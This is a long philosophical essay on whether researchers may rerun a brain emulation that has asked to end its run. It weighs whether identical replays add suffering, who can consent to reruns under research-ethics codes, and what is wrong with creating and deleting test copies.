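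An operator could also exploit the emulation's uncertainty about which copy it is. Elga says he is uncomfortable that Dr. Evil could defend himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in the same mental state as his own, each due to be tortured if it surrenders. The senders could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, so that the fate of the Earth would depend on what Elga calls a "brain race". An operator could similarly announce that he will run a million copies of the emulation from minute 40 and torment any that ask to stop. If the emulation believes him and reasons as Elga recommends, it will not ask to stop. Researchers therefore can't interpret a low recurrence rate unless they know what the emulation had heard about the fate of its copies.

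### When the copies disagree

Suppose that of the 20 instances that heard the neutral question without relief, 14 ask to stop and 6 say they want to carry on. The researchers need not treat this as a majority vote for stopping, because the 20 instances are now in different states and the researchers could grant each one's request without affecting the others.

Discussions of such cases usually start from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which considers a person who divides, for example because surgeons put the two halves of the brain into separate bodies and both go on working. As Chalmers (2014) summarises it in *Mind Uploading*, Parfit concludes that the original person isn't identical to either survivor but has a special relation to both, which we might call survival, and that this relation is what matters, rather than identity. Chalmers applies the idea to a man named Dave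 whose brain is uploaded without being destroyed, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally regard himself as the original and DigiDave as a copy with fewer rights, for instance to Dave's possessions and friends. But if Dave survives as both, it is hard to say why DigiDave should have fewer rights, and Chalmers leaves the question open.

Ranking one instance of an emulation above the others is even harder to justify than ranking BioDave first, because BioDave at least has the original brain. All 20 instances run the same program from the same snapshot, and the first run differs from them only in having started earlier. The theory that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely doesn't help either, because the 20 are equally close to the emulation at minute 40. The volunteer could name one instance as the owner of the family house, and a court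 might respect that, but it wouldn't be a reason to keep running an instance that had asked to stop.

So a request should bind the researchers only for the instance that makes it. The 14 that ask to stop cannot ask on behalf of the 6 that don't, any more than one twin can refuse an operation for the other, and the 6 cannot require the 14 to carry on. The copies disagree about whether to go on, which is the only thing anyone is asking them. That answers the strongest objection, which is that, unlike twins, they were one person five minutes ago and agree about almost everything. The split of 14 to 6 has no authority as a vote, but it is useful evidence about the paused instance, since it suggests that a neutral question brings out the request less often than the leading remark did.

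Some requests affect more than the instance that makes them. An instance might ask the researchers to end its run and delete the minute 40 snapshot, so that no later instance wakes up with its headache. Another might want the snapshot kept as a backup. The two have an equal claim to it, because it records a past they share. The researchers could keep the snapshot and promise not to run it, which would spare future instances the headache, but the first instance would have to trust them.

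Suppose the paused instance asked to stop because of the headache, and a copy given a painkiller is happy to carry on. The researchers can resume the paused instance with the painkiller and ask it again. It would be a mistake to end the paused run and keep the relieved copy instead, even though each instance would get what it requested. If Parfit is right, very little would be lost, because the relieved copy has everything the paused instance had except its last minute or so. But if the paused instance is a person in its own right, the researchers would have ended her life without telling her that they could treat her pain.

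## Does each rerun create new suffering?

In the test with the painkiller, 40 of the 80 instances got no relief, and each could spend five minutes with a headache. That is up to 200 minutes of pain in total, if an emulation can feel pain and each instance's pain counts separately. Forty patients with headaches are forty sufferers, but the pain of exact replays may not count separately, because they all go through the same sequence of states. If identical runs contain only one experience between them, researchers could replay a painful minute any number of times without adding pain.

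### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in the same conscious state, alike down to their atoms, produce two experiences or one. On the duplication view, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike, and on the unification view, there is a single experience produced by both brains. The number of people is a separate question, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

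To show that the disagreement is substantive, Bostrom imagines someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. On the unification view, the copy adds no pain, so there is no obvious moral objection to making it. On the duplication view, it adds a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. Bostrom accepts the duplication view, partly because he finds it farfetched that torturing someone would be less wrong just because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere.

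Two of his other arguments start from the possibility that the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe, random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would then occur whatever we did, so on the unification view nobody could cause or prevent one. A commenter on *waterfall ethics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts a similar conclusion, arguing that simulating torture only lets us observe suffering that exists anyway, so running the simulation again does no further harm. But anyone who believes this also has no reason to honour a request to stop, because the experiences the emulation wants to avoid would exist whether or not the researchers ended its run.

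The second argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a small fraction of observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. We can trust our own reading because, if the true value is 2.7, far more observers measure 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 exists just once. The correct reading would then be no more common than the mistaken one, and measurements would give us no evidence of the true temperature.

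Bostrom found only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who explicitly defended the unification view. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps one small part at a time until all the matter in each brain has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would never move across the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, one for each lump of brain matter, whether or not we say the brains moved.

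A defender of unification could answer the infinite-universe objection by counting runs as one experience only if they occur in the same laboratory or the same century. But she would then have to explain why distance in space or time matters, and the case of the copied brain in pain would remain a problem. Bostrom's arguments don't refute unification, since they show only that it has consequences few people would accept, but they make it a poor basis for assuming that replays add no suffering.

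### Fractions of an experience

Computers also raise the question of when one experience becomes two. Bostrom describes a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings. He imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire and component, slides an insulating sheet into it, and then pulls the halves apart to make two computers. Imagining the plane changes nothing, and neither does separating halves that are already insulated from each other, so the second experience must begin when the sheet goes in. Before that, if one half of a wire were blocked, current would flow through the other half. Afterwards, each half would run independently if someone changed its inputs. The same current flows in both cases, and the difference is in what would have happened under other conditions.

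The insulation could also be imperfect. Bostrom considers a single computer with unreliable logic gates, the components that combine 0s and 1s. Each gives the right output with a probability of, say, 99 per cent. The computer would nearly always make errors in a long program, but it might run one correctly by luck. If the gates were perfectly reliable, the program would produce its full experience, but if their outputs were pure chance, even a correct run would produce none. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience vanishes suddenly at some exact level of reliability between the two. It can't fade by losing parts either, because every part of the program is equally unreliable. He concludes that the quantity of experience declines smoothly, so that a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. A pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 and feel exactly the same to the sufferer. There would be less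 of it in the way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

An emulation with noisy synapses doesn't necessarily suffer less than one without noise. The noise in a simulator like NEST is part of the program, and reliable hardware carries out every step of it. Bostrom's fractions arise only when the hardware itself is erratic. An operator also couldn't reduce the suffering in replays by running them on bad chips. A gate that works 99 per cent of the time has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of performing a thousand operations in a row correctly, so the replay would almost never finish correctly.

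Engineers could more easily multiply an experience by accident. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether a computer that simulates a brain three times, and takes a majority vote to correct errors, produces three consciousnesses. On the duplication view it would if the three simulations ran independently, so a routine safety measure would triple the emulation's pain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, lists Bostrom's divided computer as the slicing problem. Someone who finds it absurd that dividing a computer with a sheet of insulation could double a pain may conclude instead that computers feel no pain.

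### Good lives and bad minutes

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks a similar question about happy lives. Alice, Bob and others are 21 years old and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Scientists have time to scan them and could then emulate the rest of their lives in closed simulated worlds that nobody outside observes. They can run N different people once each or run Alice's life N times, which would probably be cheaper because it needs only one scan. Every run of Alice uses the same prepared string of random numbers, so the repeats are exact replays. Kent finds it hard to see why it should matter whether the scientists run them at the same time on different computers or one after another.

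If each life has a positive value V, then N runs of Alice have a value of NV, the same as N different lives. Kent finds it hard to believe that they are equally good. He uses the term "replication inferiority" for the view that repeating Alice is worth less than emulating different people. A stronger view, "replication futility", is that running Alice N times is worth no more than running her once. Kent thinks Parfit leaned toward this view. Parfit noticed that a person who divides in two would have twice as many years to live, but he judged division only about as good as ordinary survival.

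Kent assumes that the emulated lives are good, whereas the researchers in the invented case would be repeating a bad minute. His reasons for discounting repeats have to be checked one by one, and most of them fail for pain:

| Reason to value repeats less | Does it apply to pain? |
|---|---|
| All the runs amount to one set of experiences | Yes, because there would be no second pain |
| The universe already contains Alice's life, and a billion copies are less interesting than a billion different people | No, because a pain doesn't have to be interesting to be bad |
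| It is unfair to give Alice N lives and others none | It points the other way, since it is also unfair to give one person all the pain |
| A person promised an extra year would feel little gratitude for exact repeats of it | Doubtful, since many people would object to repeats of a painful minute even if they forgot each one |

The first reason restates the unification view. Without that view, little remains to support futility for suffering. Kent himself points out that the usual explanation of diminishing value, that the eleventh orange pleases us less than the first, does not work for Alice, because no run of Alice remembers the others. For the same reason, an emulation wouldn't get used to its headache by the tenth replay.

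Someone who minds a second suffering Alice can consistently be indifferent to a second happy one, so counting ten identical pains as ten doesn't require counting a billion identical happy lives as a billion. Many people already treat good and bad differently when they think about having children. They think it wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but they don't think anyone has a duty to create a child who will be happy.

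### Recomputing and playing back

Listening to a sound recording of the emulation's last minute would hurt nobody, even if rerunning the minute would. The boundary between the two is hard to find. Another LessWrong post, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, describes five things that someone might do to a man called John Smith:

- **A.** Torture him, then restore his brain and body so that no trace remains.
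- **B.** Scan his brain and simulate ten seconds of torture over and over.
- **C.** Store every step of that simulation, then load the steps into memory one after another without calculating anything.
- **D.** Do the same with the steps encrypted and the key lost.
- **E.** Encrypt them with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so that without the key the data could equally well decode to a contented brain.

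The first case, torturing John Smith and then restoring him, is plainly wrong. The last amounts to writing random bytes to memory, which can hardly matter to anyone. So either the first case is acceptable after all, or two neighbouring cases differ morally, though each looks like a small technical change from the one before.

Many of the replies draw the line between B and C. One argument is that the torture happened when the simulation first ran, and that moving the results around afterwards adds no more. Another is that playback breaks the chain of causes. Changing one step of a simulation alters all the steps that follow, but replacing one step of a recording with a picture of a beach leaves the next step unchanged. The poster replies that a computer could choose at random at each step whether to calculate the next state or fetch it from storage. The states would be identical either way,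 and no outside observer could tell which it had done.

Bostrom's discussion of partly divided computers suggests one way to treat reruns that mix stored and calculated steps. He thinks a second experience begins only when a large enough part of the computer has run separately for long enough to have produced an experience by itself. By the same reasoning, a single calculated step between two stored ones might contain no experience, while several calculated seconds could contain a good deal. To inspect only the emulation's speech circuits, researchers might therefore recompute just those circuits and feed them recorded signals from the rest of the brain.

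An exact replay is a clear case of B, even though everyone knows how the minute will end, because the computer still calculates each state from the previous one. Playing back a full recording would be harmless, but it could provide no new information.

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) raises the same problem for brains with a thought experiment. Experimenters record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. They then use electrodes to make the same neurons fire in the same pattern, and her finger presses the button again. Next they block all her synapses, which doesn't change the firing, and finally they remove her visual cortex and keep stimulating it. If spikes are enough for her to see green, she should still see it when her neurons are scattered across the world. If she stops seeing it at the first replay,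 the same activity can occur with and without experience.

The same researchers built a small working version for *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), with five simulated neurons that all fired only when the light was green. Each neuron had a simulated electrode that compared its activity with a recording of its response to green and corrected any difference. When the researchers showed the green light again, the electrodes had nothing to correct, so the neurons went on causing one another to fire. But the network would now have produced the "green" pattern for a red light too. Many philosophers hold that consciousness depends on computation, and that a computation includes what a system would do with other inputs. On that view, the electrodes altered or abolished the experience even though they corrected nothing. Gidon and colleagues take this as a challenge to the view.

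Researchers could build a device like this by accident. To protect an exact replay from memory errors, they might compare each state with a stored log and overwrite any that differed. If the hardware worked perfectly, this check would never change anything, but it would still prevent the emulation from doing anything different. Bostrom's account faces the same difficulty, because his insulation also affects only what would have happened in other circumstances. It would be reckless to conclude that the error check had made the replay painless, since the computer would still carry out every calculation from the first run, when the emulation asked to stop.

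Aaronson speculates that a conscious system may have to keep amplifying microscopic physical fluctuations into irreversible records, which might make it impossible to copy exactly. Three simulations would then be three consciousnesses only if each depended on different fluctuations. An ordinary computer wouldn't qualify, even with a quantum source of random numbers, because an observer can copy its digital state and treat the quantum events as outside noise. The ability to copy and rerun an emulation exactly, which makes it possible to test its request, would then be a reason to think it felt nothing. Aaronson doesn't claim that this is true, and he acknowledges that it may sound deeply immoral, since it would permit torturing a machine that pleaded eloquently for its life.

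### What ten reruns would add

Suppose the first run's last minute was a minute of distress, and that researchers rerun it ten times, either exactly or with new random numbers. If every rerun is as distressing as the first run was, the views differ on how much distress this adds:

| View | Ten exact replays | Ten fresh-noise reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Unification | None | Up to 10 minutes, because the runs soon differ |
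| Replication futility, applied to pain | None | Little if the runs stay nearly identical, up to 10 minutes if they don't |
| Replication inferiority, applied to pain | Some, but less than 10 minutes' worth | Between that amount and 10 minutes' worth |
| Aaronson's speculation | None | None |
| All suffering exists anyway | None | None |

On the unification view, whether a rerun with fresh noise creates new suffering depends on what has to match. If the whole brain state has to match, the runs would diverge almost at once, since a single extra spike changed the activity of every neuron within half a second in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation. If only the feeling has to match, two runs with different spikes might share an experience for a while, perhaps when the emulation is attending only to its headache. Over a minute of conversation, though, the emulation's thoughts would probably differ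 between runs too.

### Can an informative rerun be free?

The table suggests that nobody can learn how stable an emulation's distress is without risking more of it. An exact replay is the only rerun that adds no suffering on the unification view, but it is no evidence of stability because it can't turn out differently. A fresh-noise rerun can be evidence because its outcome may change. But a run that differs from the first is no longer identical to it, so even a believer in unification has to count it as new experience.

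Kent gives a reason to doubt the last step. Suppose that once or twice in one copy of Alice's life, a spot in her visual field briefly has a slightly different shade, with no lasting effect. This should hardly change the copy's value, so if identical copies add nothing, nearly identical ones should add almost nothing. Kent thinks this holds even for differences that last a whole life, as long as they stay small and don't otherwise significantly affect what Alice experiences.

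This does weaken the argument, because a rerun can be informative even if it turns out the same, as long as it could have turned out differently. If three fresh-noise reruns end in the same request, with almost the same words and the same headache, the researchers have nearly ruled out a passing fluctuation. Yet the three reruns might be so alike that, by Kent's reasoning, they add very little distress. Reruns that confirm a stable request would then add the least new experience. Reruns in which the emulation chats about its plans would count more as separate experiences, but those experiences might be happier.

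Few reruns would probably be so alike. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) considers two copies of a man named Bob whose experiences are identical except that one sees a 0 and the other a 1 in an experiment. Even this difference should subtly affect their later moods and behaviour. Fresh noise introduces far more differences than that in a minute, and researchers can't pick out the runs that will stay close to the first without running them. They would also need to define "close". Kent would like a measure of the distance between two lives, but he says he has no fully satisfactory answers and knows of nobody who claims to.

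Kent's principle conflicts with the unification view. On the unification view, an exact replay adds no pain, but a run in which one spot has a different shade adds a complete second experience, including all its pain. By Kent's principle, such a small change can't matter that much. We could remove the jump by holding either that the slightly different run adds almost no pain or that the exact replay adds the full pain again, as on the duplication view.

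For pain, the second way is more convincing. Kent asks whether the lives of two sheep are very different, and the question becomes pressing if both sheep have the same broken leg. A vet wouldn't think the second leg less worth treating because the animals were so alike. Kent warns against counting people living now for less because they resemble each other, and suggests treating any two of them as too different for the issue to arise. An emulation's reruns are alike enough for it to arise, but the researchers made them that way, and it would be strange if that gave the researchers permission to hurt them.

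### Acting as if the emulation can suffer

Researchers will have to decide whether to run a test before anyone has settled these questions, or even whether an emulation can feel anything. Sandberg told Live Science that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so he recommends caution. His paper on the ethics of emulation, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, advises us to assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. He was a little more tentative with Gizmodo, saying that "perhaps" this would be best. The paper proposes the principle for animals, so if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In the invented case, the principle means that researchers should act as though the emulation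 is in pain at minute 40 if the volunteer would have been.

The principle covers how to treat one run but not how to count several, because no biological person has ever gone through the same minute twice in exactly the same state. The nearest human case is John Smith, who is tortured, restored with no memory of it, and tortured again. Few people would say that the second time didn't count. Researchers who are unsure can also weigh the possibilities. For example, they might give a probability of 0.5 to the emulation's feeling pain and, if it does, 0.8 to the duplication view and 0.2 to unification. Ten exact replays of a painful minute would then add an expected 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 minutes of pain. Ten fresh-noise reruns that count in full on both views would add 10 × 0.5 = 5 minutes. These probabilities are invented, but for anyone who thinks duplication likely, exact replays add only slightly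 less expected pain than fresh-noise reruns.

Sandberg's advice doesn't rule out reruns. He told Live Science that a moral person tries to avoid causing unnecessary suffering, even to an animal. So the researchers would have to show that the painful minutes were necessary and count every instance that might suffer.

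## Who can consent to a rerun, and who may be wronged by it?

A volunteer in a drug trial can leave whenever she likes, and the researchers can't keep her for another week to find out whether she means it. The emulation in the invented case is also taking part in an experiment, so when it asks the researchers to end its run, it is also asking to leave. A rerun from minute 40 therefore looks like further research on someone who has just withdrawn, which would be a problem even if reruns added no suffering.

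### The right to leave

The right to withdraw goes back to the Nuremberg Code, ten rules for experiments on people that came out of the trial of Karl Brandt and other Nazi officials for crimes against humanity. Article 9, as it appears in LSU Law's *The Nuremberg Code*, lets a subject end the experiment once he reaches a state in which going on "seems to him to be impossible". He judges this for himself and doesn't have to convince anybody. Article 10 requires the scientist to be ready to stop at any stage if he has good reason to think that continuing is likely to injure or kill the subject. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal, whatever state they are in.

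The emulation has made two requests, one to leave the experiment and one to end the run. Doctors ask a patient who wants to die to repeat her request because death is final, but a research participant who wants to go home only has to say so once. The researchers can therefore grant the request to leave immediately, by pausing the run, and take more time over the request to end it. A paused emulation hasn't fully left the experiment, since the researchers still hold its state, but nobody is experimenting on it.

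If the instance that researchers restore from minute 40 is the same person as the one that asked to stop, that person has withdrawn. If it is somebody new, the researchers have enrolled a participant without asking. They might say that the restored instance hasn't withdrawn from anything, but they can't treat it as a different person to ignore the withdrawal and as the same person to rely on the old consent. They might also compare the snapshot to data collected before a participant left, which scientists often keep. That comparison is reasonable while the snapshot is in storage, but once they run it, it can have a headache and ask to leave.

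### Testing for the emulation's own good

A better reply for the researchers is that the test protects the emulation. A fault may have produced the request, and if they act on it immediately, they may end the run of an emulation that would have been glad to continue after a repair. On this view, a rerun is more like a hospital assessment than research. If a confused patient pulls out her drip and demands to go home, her doctor checks that she understands what will happen to her before he lets her leave.

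Bradley and Saad accept the principle behind this reply. They agree that causing suffering isn't always wrong, and point out that many medical treatments hurt people to prevent something worse. They don't think this excuses the company that builds Emma, the emulation in their story, because nearly all of her suffering is avoidable and very little of it is for her benefit. By the same standard, any suffering a rerun causes has to be hard to avoid and mostly for the emulation's benefit.

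Many reruns would be avoidable. If the researchers have already decided to end the run, or to continue it whatever happens, the result can't protect anybody. They also shouldn't use reruns to learn something they could find out by treating the paused instance's headache and asking it again. Article 2 of the Nuremberg Code similarly requires an experiment to yield results that no other method could provide.

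It is harder to show that a rerun benefits the one who suffers. The paused instance gains from the test, but the copies have the headaches. Bradley and Saad discuss a company that tries to compensate an emulation for harming it by giving it plenty of pleasure. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that he couldn't justify punching a colleague on the nose by mentioning that he once helped her get a pay rise. They add that compensation works even less well between different lives, since a thief doesn't make amends to his victim by giving a stranger a generous present. By the same reasoning, saving the paused instance from a mistaken ending doesn't compensate a copy that spent five minutes in pain before the researchers deleted it.

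Anyone who shares Parfit's view that identity matters less than we think could object that the copy is hardly a stranger to the paused instance, since the two shared a single life until minute 40. Most people would put up with a five-minute headache to stop somebody from ending their life by mistake, and the copy might well feel the same about an instance so close to itself. This makes the test easier to defend, but it is a reason to ask for the copy's agreement, not to do without it.

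The argument from protection best supports tests on the paused instance, such as examining its stored state or asking what is wrong. It can also justify a rerun if the result might prevent the emulation from being ended by mistake, no gentler test would be enough, and someone entitled to consent has done so.

### Who could agree?

Under article 1 of the Nuremberg Code, a subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free from force and deceit, and know the experiment's purpose, length and foreseeable hazards. Four parties might consent to a rerun, but none of them meets all of these conditions.

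Before the scan, the volunteer is clear-headed, has time to think and can consult a lawyer. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that if emulation preserves a person's identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure. If it creates a new person, though, the volunteer has consented on somebody else's behalf.

She also can't be very well informed. Bradley and Saad raise the possibility of "alien harms", which people can neither undergo nor imagine, much as we can't imagine what a bat's senses are like. A consent form couldn't describe such harms. The Carboncopies Foundation (2025) says its ethics framework, which will cover patients' informed consent, is still in development. It also says nobody yet has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The first volunteers would therefore know little about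 the risks, though later ones could learn from the experiences of earlier emulations.

Even a well-informed volunteer can't sign away the right to withdraw. But she could agree in advance to a few reruns, much as some people with recurrent mental illness ask their doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. She might write, "If I seem confused and ask you to stop, check with up to three reruns before you end anything." That would cover a small test to protect her from a mistake, but not a hundred reruns for a research paper.

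The researchers could resume the instance that asked to stop and ask whether they may rerun it from a minute before the request, to check that the request is stable. It knows better than anybody what that minute was like. Its confusion needn't disqualify it, because agreeing to a rerun is a much simpler decision than ending its life. But the copies would start before it agreed and would not remember agreeing, so its "yes" is permission for something that will happen to others. If it says "no", the researchers should not make the reruns. It might lose some protection against a mistaken ending, but we let patients refuse useful scans even though they lose protection too.

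Researchers who restore a copy from a snapshot face what Bradley and Saad call a start-up problem. Emma can't consent to the process that makes her able to consent, because it has to come first. Likewise, the researchers have to start a copy before they can ask whether it agrees to run. Running it without consent for a few seconds may be forgivable, but then they have to decide what to tell it. Saying "In a minute you will probably ask us to end your life" would spoil the test, but otherwise the copy won't know the most important fact about what it is agreeing to.

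Psychologists sometimes mislead participants and explain afterwards, but nobody can explain anything to a copy after deleting it. Bradley and Saad count deception among the wrongs that Emma suffers, because it happens on an enormous scale and mainly for other people's benefit. They add that this view doesn't require thinking every lie is wrong. A researcher who says nothing for five minutes to protect the emulation does something much less serious, but the copy still hasn't given informed consent.

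The researchers could avoid most of this by asking earlier. At minute 0, they could explain the possible tests and ask the emulation to agree that they may sometimes test it without telling it. Any snapshot saved after it agrees will contain that memory, so a copy restored from minute 20 or minute 40 will remember consenting and can withdraw its consent. Hanson expects emulations to accept something similar, agreeing to spend time in simulations that they can't tell apart from reality. He also expects them to suspect a simulation whenever their situation is unusual, and to be especially loyal and reliable as a result. That would suit an employer but cause a problem for researchers, who need to know what the emulation says when it isn't on its best behaviour.

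Bradley and Saad also have doubts about consent from minds that somebody is altering. Emma's designers shape the beliefs and values with which she would consent. Even without deception, Bradley and Saad find something morally dubious about engineering a person's agreement to severe harm that isn't mainly for her benefit, and they want better evidence of consent in such cases. They compare this to medicine, where donating a kidney to a stranger requires much stronger evidence of consent than a routine procedure that helps the patient. In the invented case, this doubt begins to matter when the engineers repair a parameter. If the repaired emulation then cheerfully agrees to more tests, the researchers can't be sure whether the repair removed its confusion or its objections. Bradley and Saad's other doubt, that consent may not last, applies from the beginning, because the emulation agreed at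 minute 0 but was muddling names by minute 41.

Builders might try to avoid these difficulties by designing an emulation that wants to be tested. Bradley and Saad discuss a similar case from Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza. Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument whose makers have given it a deep wish to plunge into the sun and send back data. It knows where the wish came from and joyfully approves of it. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody could build Emma with such values from the start, because the values would have to emerge from long training. They also think it would be wrong to create instances of her purely for testing, even if those instances wanted nothing more. Someone who judges the test by whether the copy is content will disagree. But an emulation that wanted to be tested would be a poor subject for finding out whether it wanted to stop.

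When a patient can't consent, a legally authorised representative can do so for her. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the research must then be likely to benefit her or carry only minimal risk and burden, and researchers should respect her refusal if she can express one. A guardian could therefore approve a short test that might save the emulation from a mistaken ending, but not a long series of reruns in which copies are in pain. The guardian shouldn't be someone who gains from the answer, which rules out an employer and perhaps an heir. A committee could decide instead, and would have less to gain, but it would know the volunteer less well. Whoever consents, article 1 of the Nuremberg Code bars the scientist from handing over the personal duty of making sure that the consent is good.

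The best arrangement would combine these sources of consent. The volunteer sets a limit before the scan, the emulation confirms it at minute 0 while it is lucid, and the instance that asks to stop can still refuse. A guardian would decide only if that instance were too confused to answer.

### Copies made for the test

Consenting to take part in a test is different from consenting to exist only for the test. If researchers make 20 copies, ask each one a question and delete them all, they may wrong the copies both in how they create them and in how they end them.

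Bradley and Saad call the first wrong "wrongful creation". They contrast Emma's makers with parents who have a child in order to love it and make it happy. The company creates Emma to use her, can foresee that it will harm her and knows that this won't be mainly for her sake. It may also have to make and destroy many versions to get one that works. All this is true of test copies to some degree. Other parts of the case against the company don't apply to them, because Emma endures the equivalent of many thousands of years of processing, while a test copy might run for five minutes.

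The second wrong is "wrongful destruction". The company routinely deletes whole copies of Emma. By ordinary moral standards, destroying someone seriously wrongs her, except in special circumstances such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad reject self-defence as an excuse here, because the early versions of Emma are too confused to threaten anybody and the company built the later ones knowing that they might be dangerous. They think the company's most promising excuse is that it has already made the copies' existence worse than being deleted.

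Researchers who delete a test copy cannot justify it as a response to a threat. If the copy asked to stop, they can at least say they did what it wanted, though they should first have checked whether a painkiller would change its mind, as they would for the first run. If it asked to continue, they cannot say even that. In the test of the neutral question, 6 of the 20 copies without pain relief said they wanted to carry on. To learn whether another person's life should end, researchers who deleted those copies would be ending six people's lives against their wishes.

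The researchers could save the six copies instead of deleting them. Bradley and Saad consider the same suggestion for Emma, and reply that backups would reduce wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation. A backup does Emma little good unless somebody runs it, and then there is another Emma, whom the company has made for its own purposes and may later want to delete. They also ask when the company should make backups and what would stop it from eventually destroying them. Keeping the six copies would take 8 to 16 petabytes at the sizes estimated earlier, which is affordable, but a saved copy loses as much as a deleted one unless somebody resumes it. The minute 40 snapshot similarly makes a mistaken ending less final, because the researchers can start again from there, but it also lets them create as many test copies as they like.

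All this assumes that emulations have interests that can be violated. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than 1 per cent that her interests are like an ordinary person's. Even 1 per cent, they argue, is a far greater risk of harm than we let airlines impose on passengers. In a test with 80 copies, the copies are all alike, so either all of them have such interests or none do. At 1 per cent, the expected number of people wronged is 0.8, but the researchers would be taking a 1 per cent chance of wronging all 80, and being careful with some copies would not protect the rest.

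### Would emulations mind?

Hanson calls the short-lived copies in his imagined economy "spurs". An emulation would make a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would end or retire before the day was over, often after an hour-long task. If emulations would see this as forgetting rather than death, as he expects, researchers who delete test copies are treating emulations as emulations would treat themselves.

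Medicine offers some support for this attitude. Patients under certain sedatives can talk and follow instructions during a procedure but remember none of it afterwards. We don't think somebody died when the drug wore off, even though an hour of experience left no memory. Deleting a copy after five minutes seems to lose even less, as long as another instance carries on with everything else the copy remembered.

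The sedated patient wakes up, but if the researchers decide that the wish to stop is settled, end the paused run and delete its snapshots, nothing will carry on from the copies that wanted to continue. Deletion is therefore most serious when the test confirms the request, because those copies may then be the last instances of the volunteer that want to live.

A spur also remembers choosing to make a copy, knowing that it might turn out to be the copy. An instance started from the minute-40 snapshot made no such choice unless the researchers asked before taking the snapshot. Hanson says that emulations who can veto copies would have a stronger sense of owning their existence. Even a copy that agreed to a short life may change its mind, and its earlier consent should not bind it, just as a doctor should not go ahead with an assisted death if the patient says at the last moment that she would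 rather live.

The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson on Econlib (2016), gives a reason to be careful with evidence that emulations accept short lives. Whoever makes the emulations controls which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and can choose docile personalities in advance. In Caplan's example, an employer creates a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel, and uses what they achieve against all the others. Emulations in such a world might accept short lives because their makers never copied the ones that objected. Hanson's forecast could be right about them and still not predict what a volunteer whom nobody selected for docility would accept, so the researchers would have to ask her.

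### Protecting a mind that others control

All these sources of consent depend on researchers respecting the answer. Chomanski argues that emulations would be extremely vulnerable, using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation depends in this way on whoever controls its hardware. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase, change or secretly copy an emulation.

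Chomanski observes that adults who make themselves vulnerable, for instance by boarding an aeroplane, choose to do so. An emulation has no say before its creation, and it may have an adult's mind yet stay as dependent as a very small child for its whole existence. Someone who thinks that the volunteer survives the scan as the emulation could say that she chose this too, but unlike the passenger, who gets off in a few hours, she would need the researchers' help to leave.

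Chomanski uses the story of Balthasar to test whether it could be right to create such a being. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alone alter the child's personality or kill it at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everybody reliably did what justice requires, but he should refuse in a world of sadists. Our world is somewhere in between, so the answer depends on what keeps people like Balthasar from abusing their power. Institutions have to work even when the people running them, including those meant to protect such beings, are selfish or ignorant.

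This makes Chomanski sceptical of the obvious safeguards. Interest groups could gain control of the licensing of creators. Inspectors might do no better than child protection services, whose investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing in several studies. He finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect participants, partly because there are no workable criteria for judging the boards. Sandberg proposed giving emulations legal ownership of their hardware, perhaps with encryption or tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski answers that someone would still have to enforce the law, and that person might be no more trustworthy than the creators.

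His alternative is competition. Emulations that earned money could pay protection agencies and switch if the service was poor. They could also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. For animal emulations, which can't sign contracts, he suggests allowing other people to sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this might give the people who sue a reason to hope for abuse, and that countries might compete for emulation research by weakening their laws.

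The evidence doesn't favour Chomanski's solution as much as he suggests. He judges existing institutions by their actual record, but his agencies have no record, and he himself calls his proposals schematic. The proposals also fit a stop request badly. An emulation that is 41 minutes old has no income to pay an agency with, and an agency that earns a fee for as long as its client runs will lose a customer whenever a request to stop succeeds. The volunteer could avoid both problems by paying a fixed sum before the scan, so that the agency earned the same whether her emulation ran for an hour or a century. A confused emulation may be closer to the animals Chomanski discusses, and a relative or a charity with the right to sue could act for it, or for copies that the researchers had deleted.

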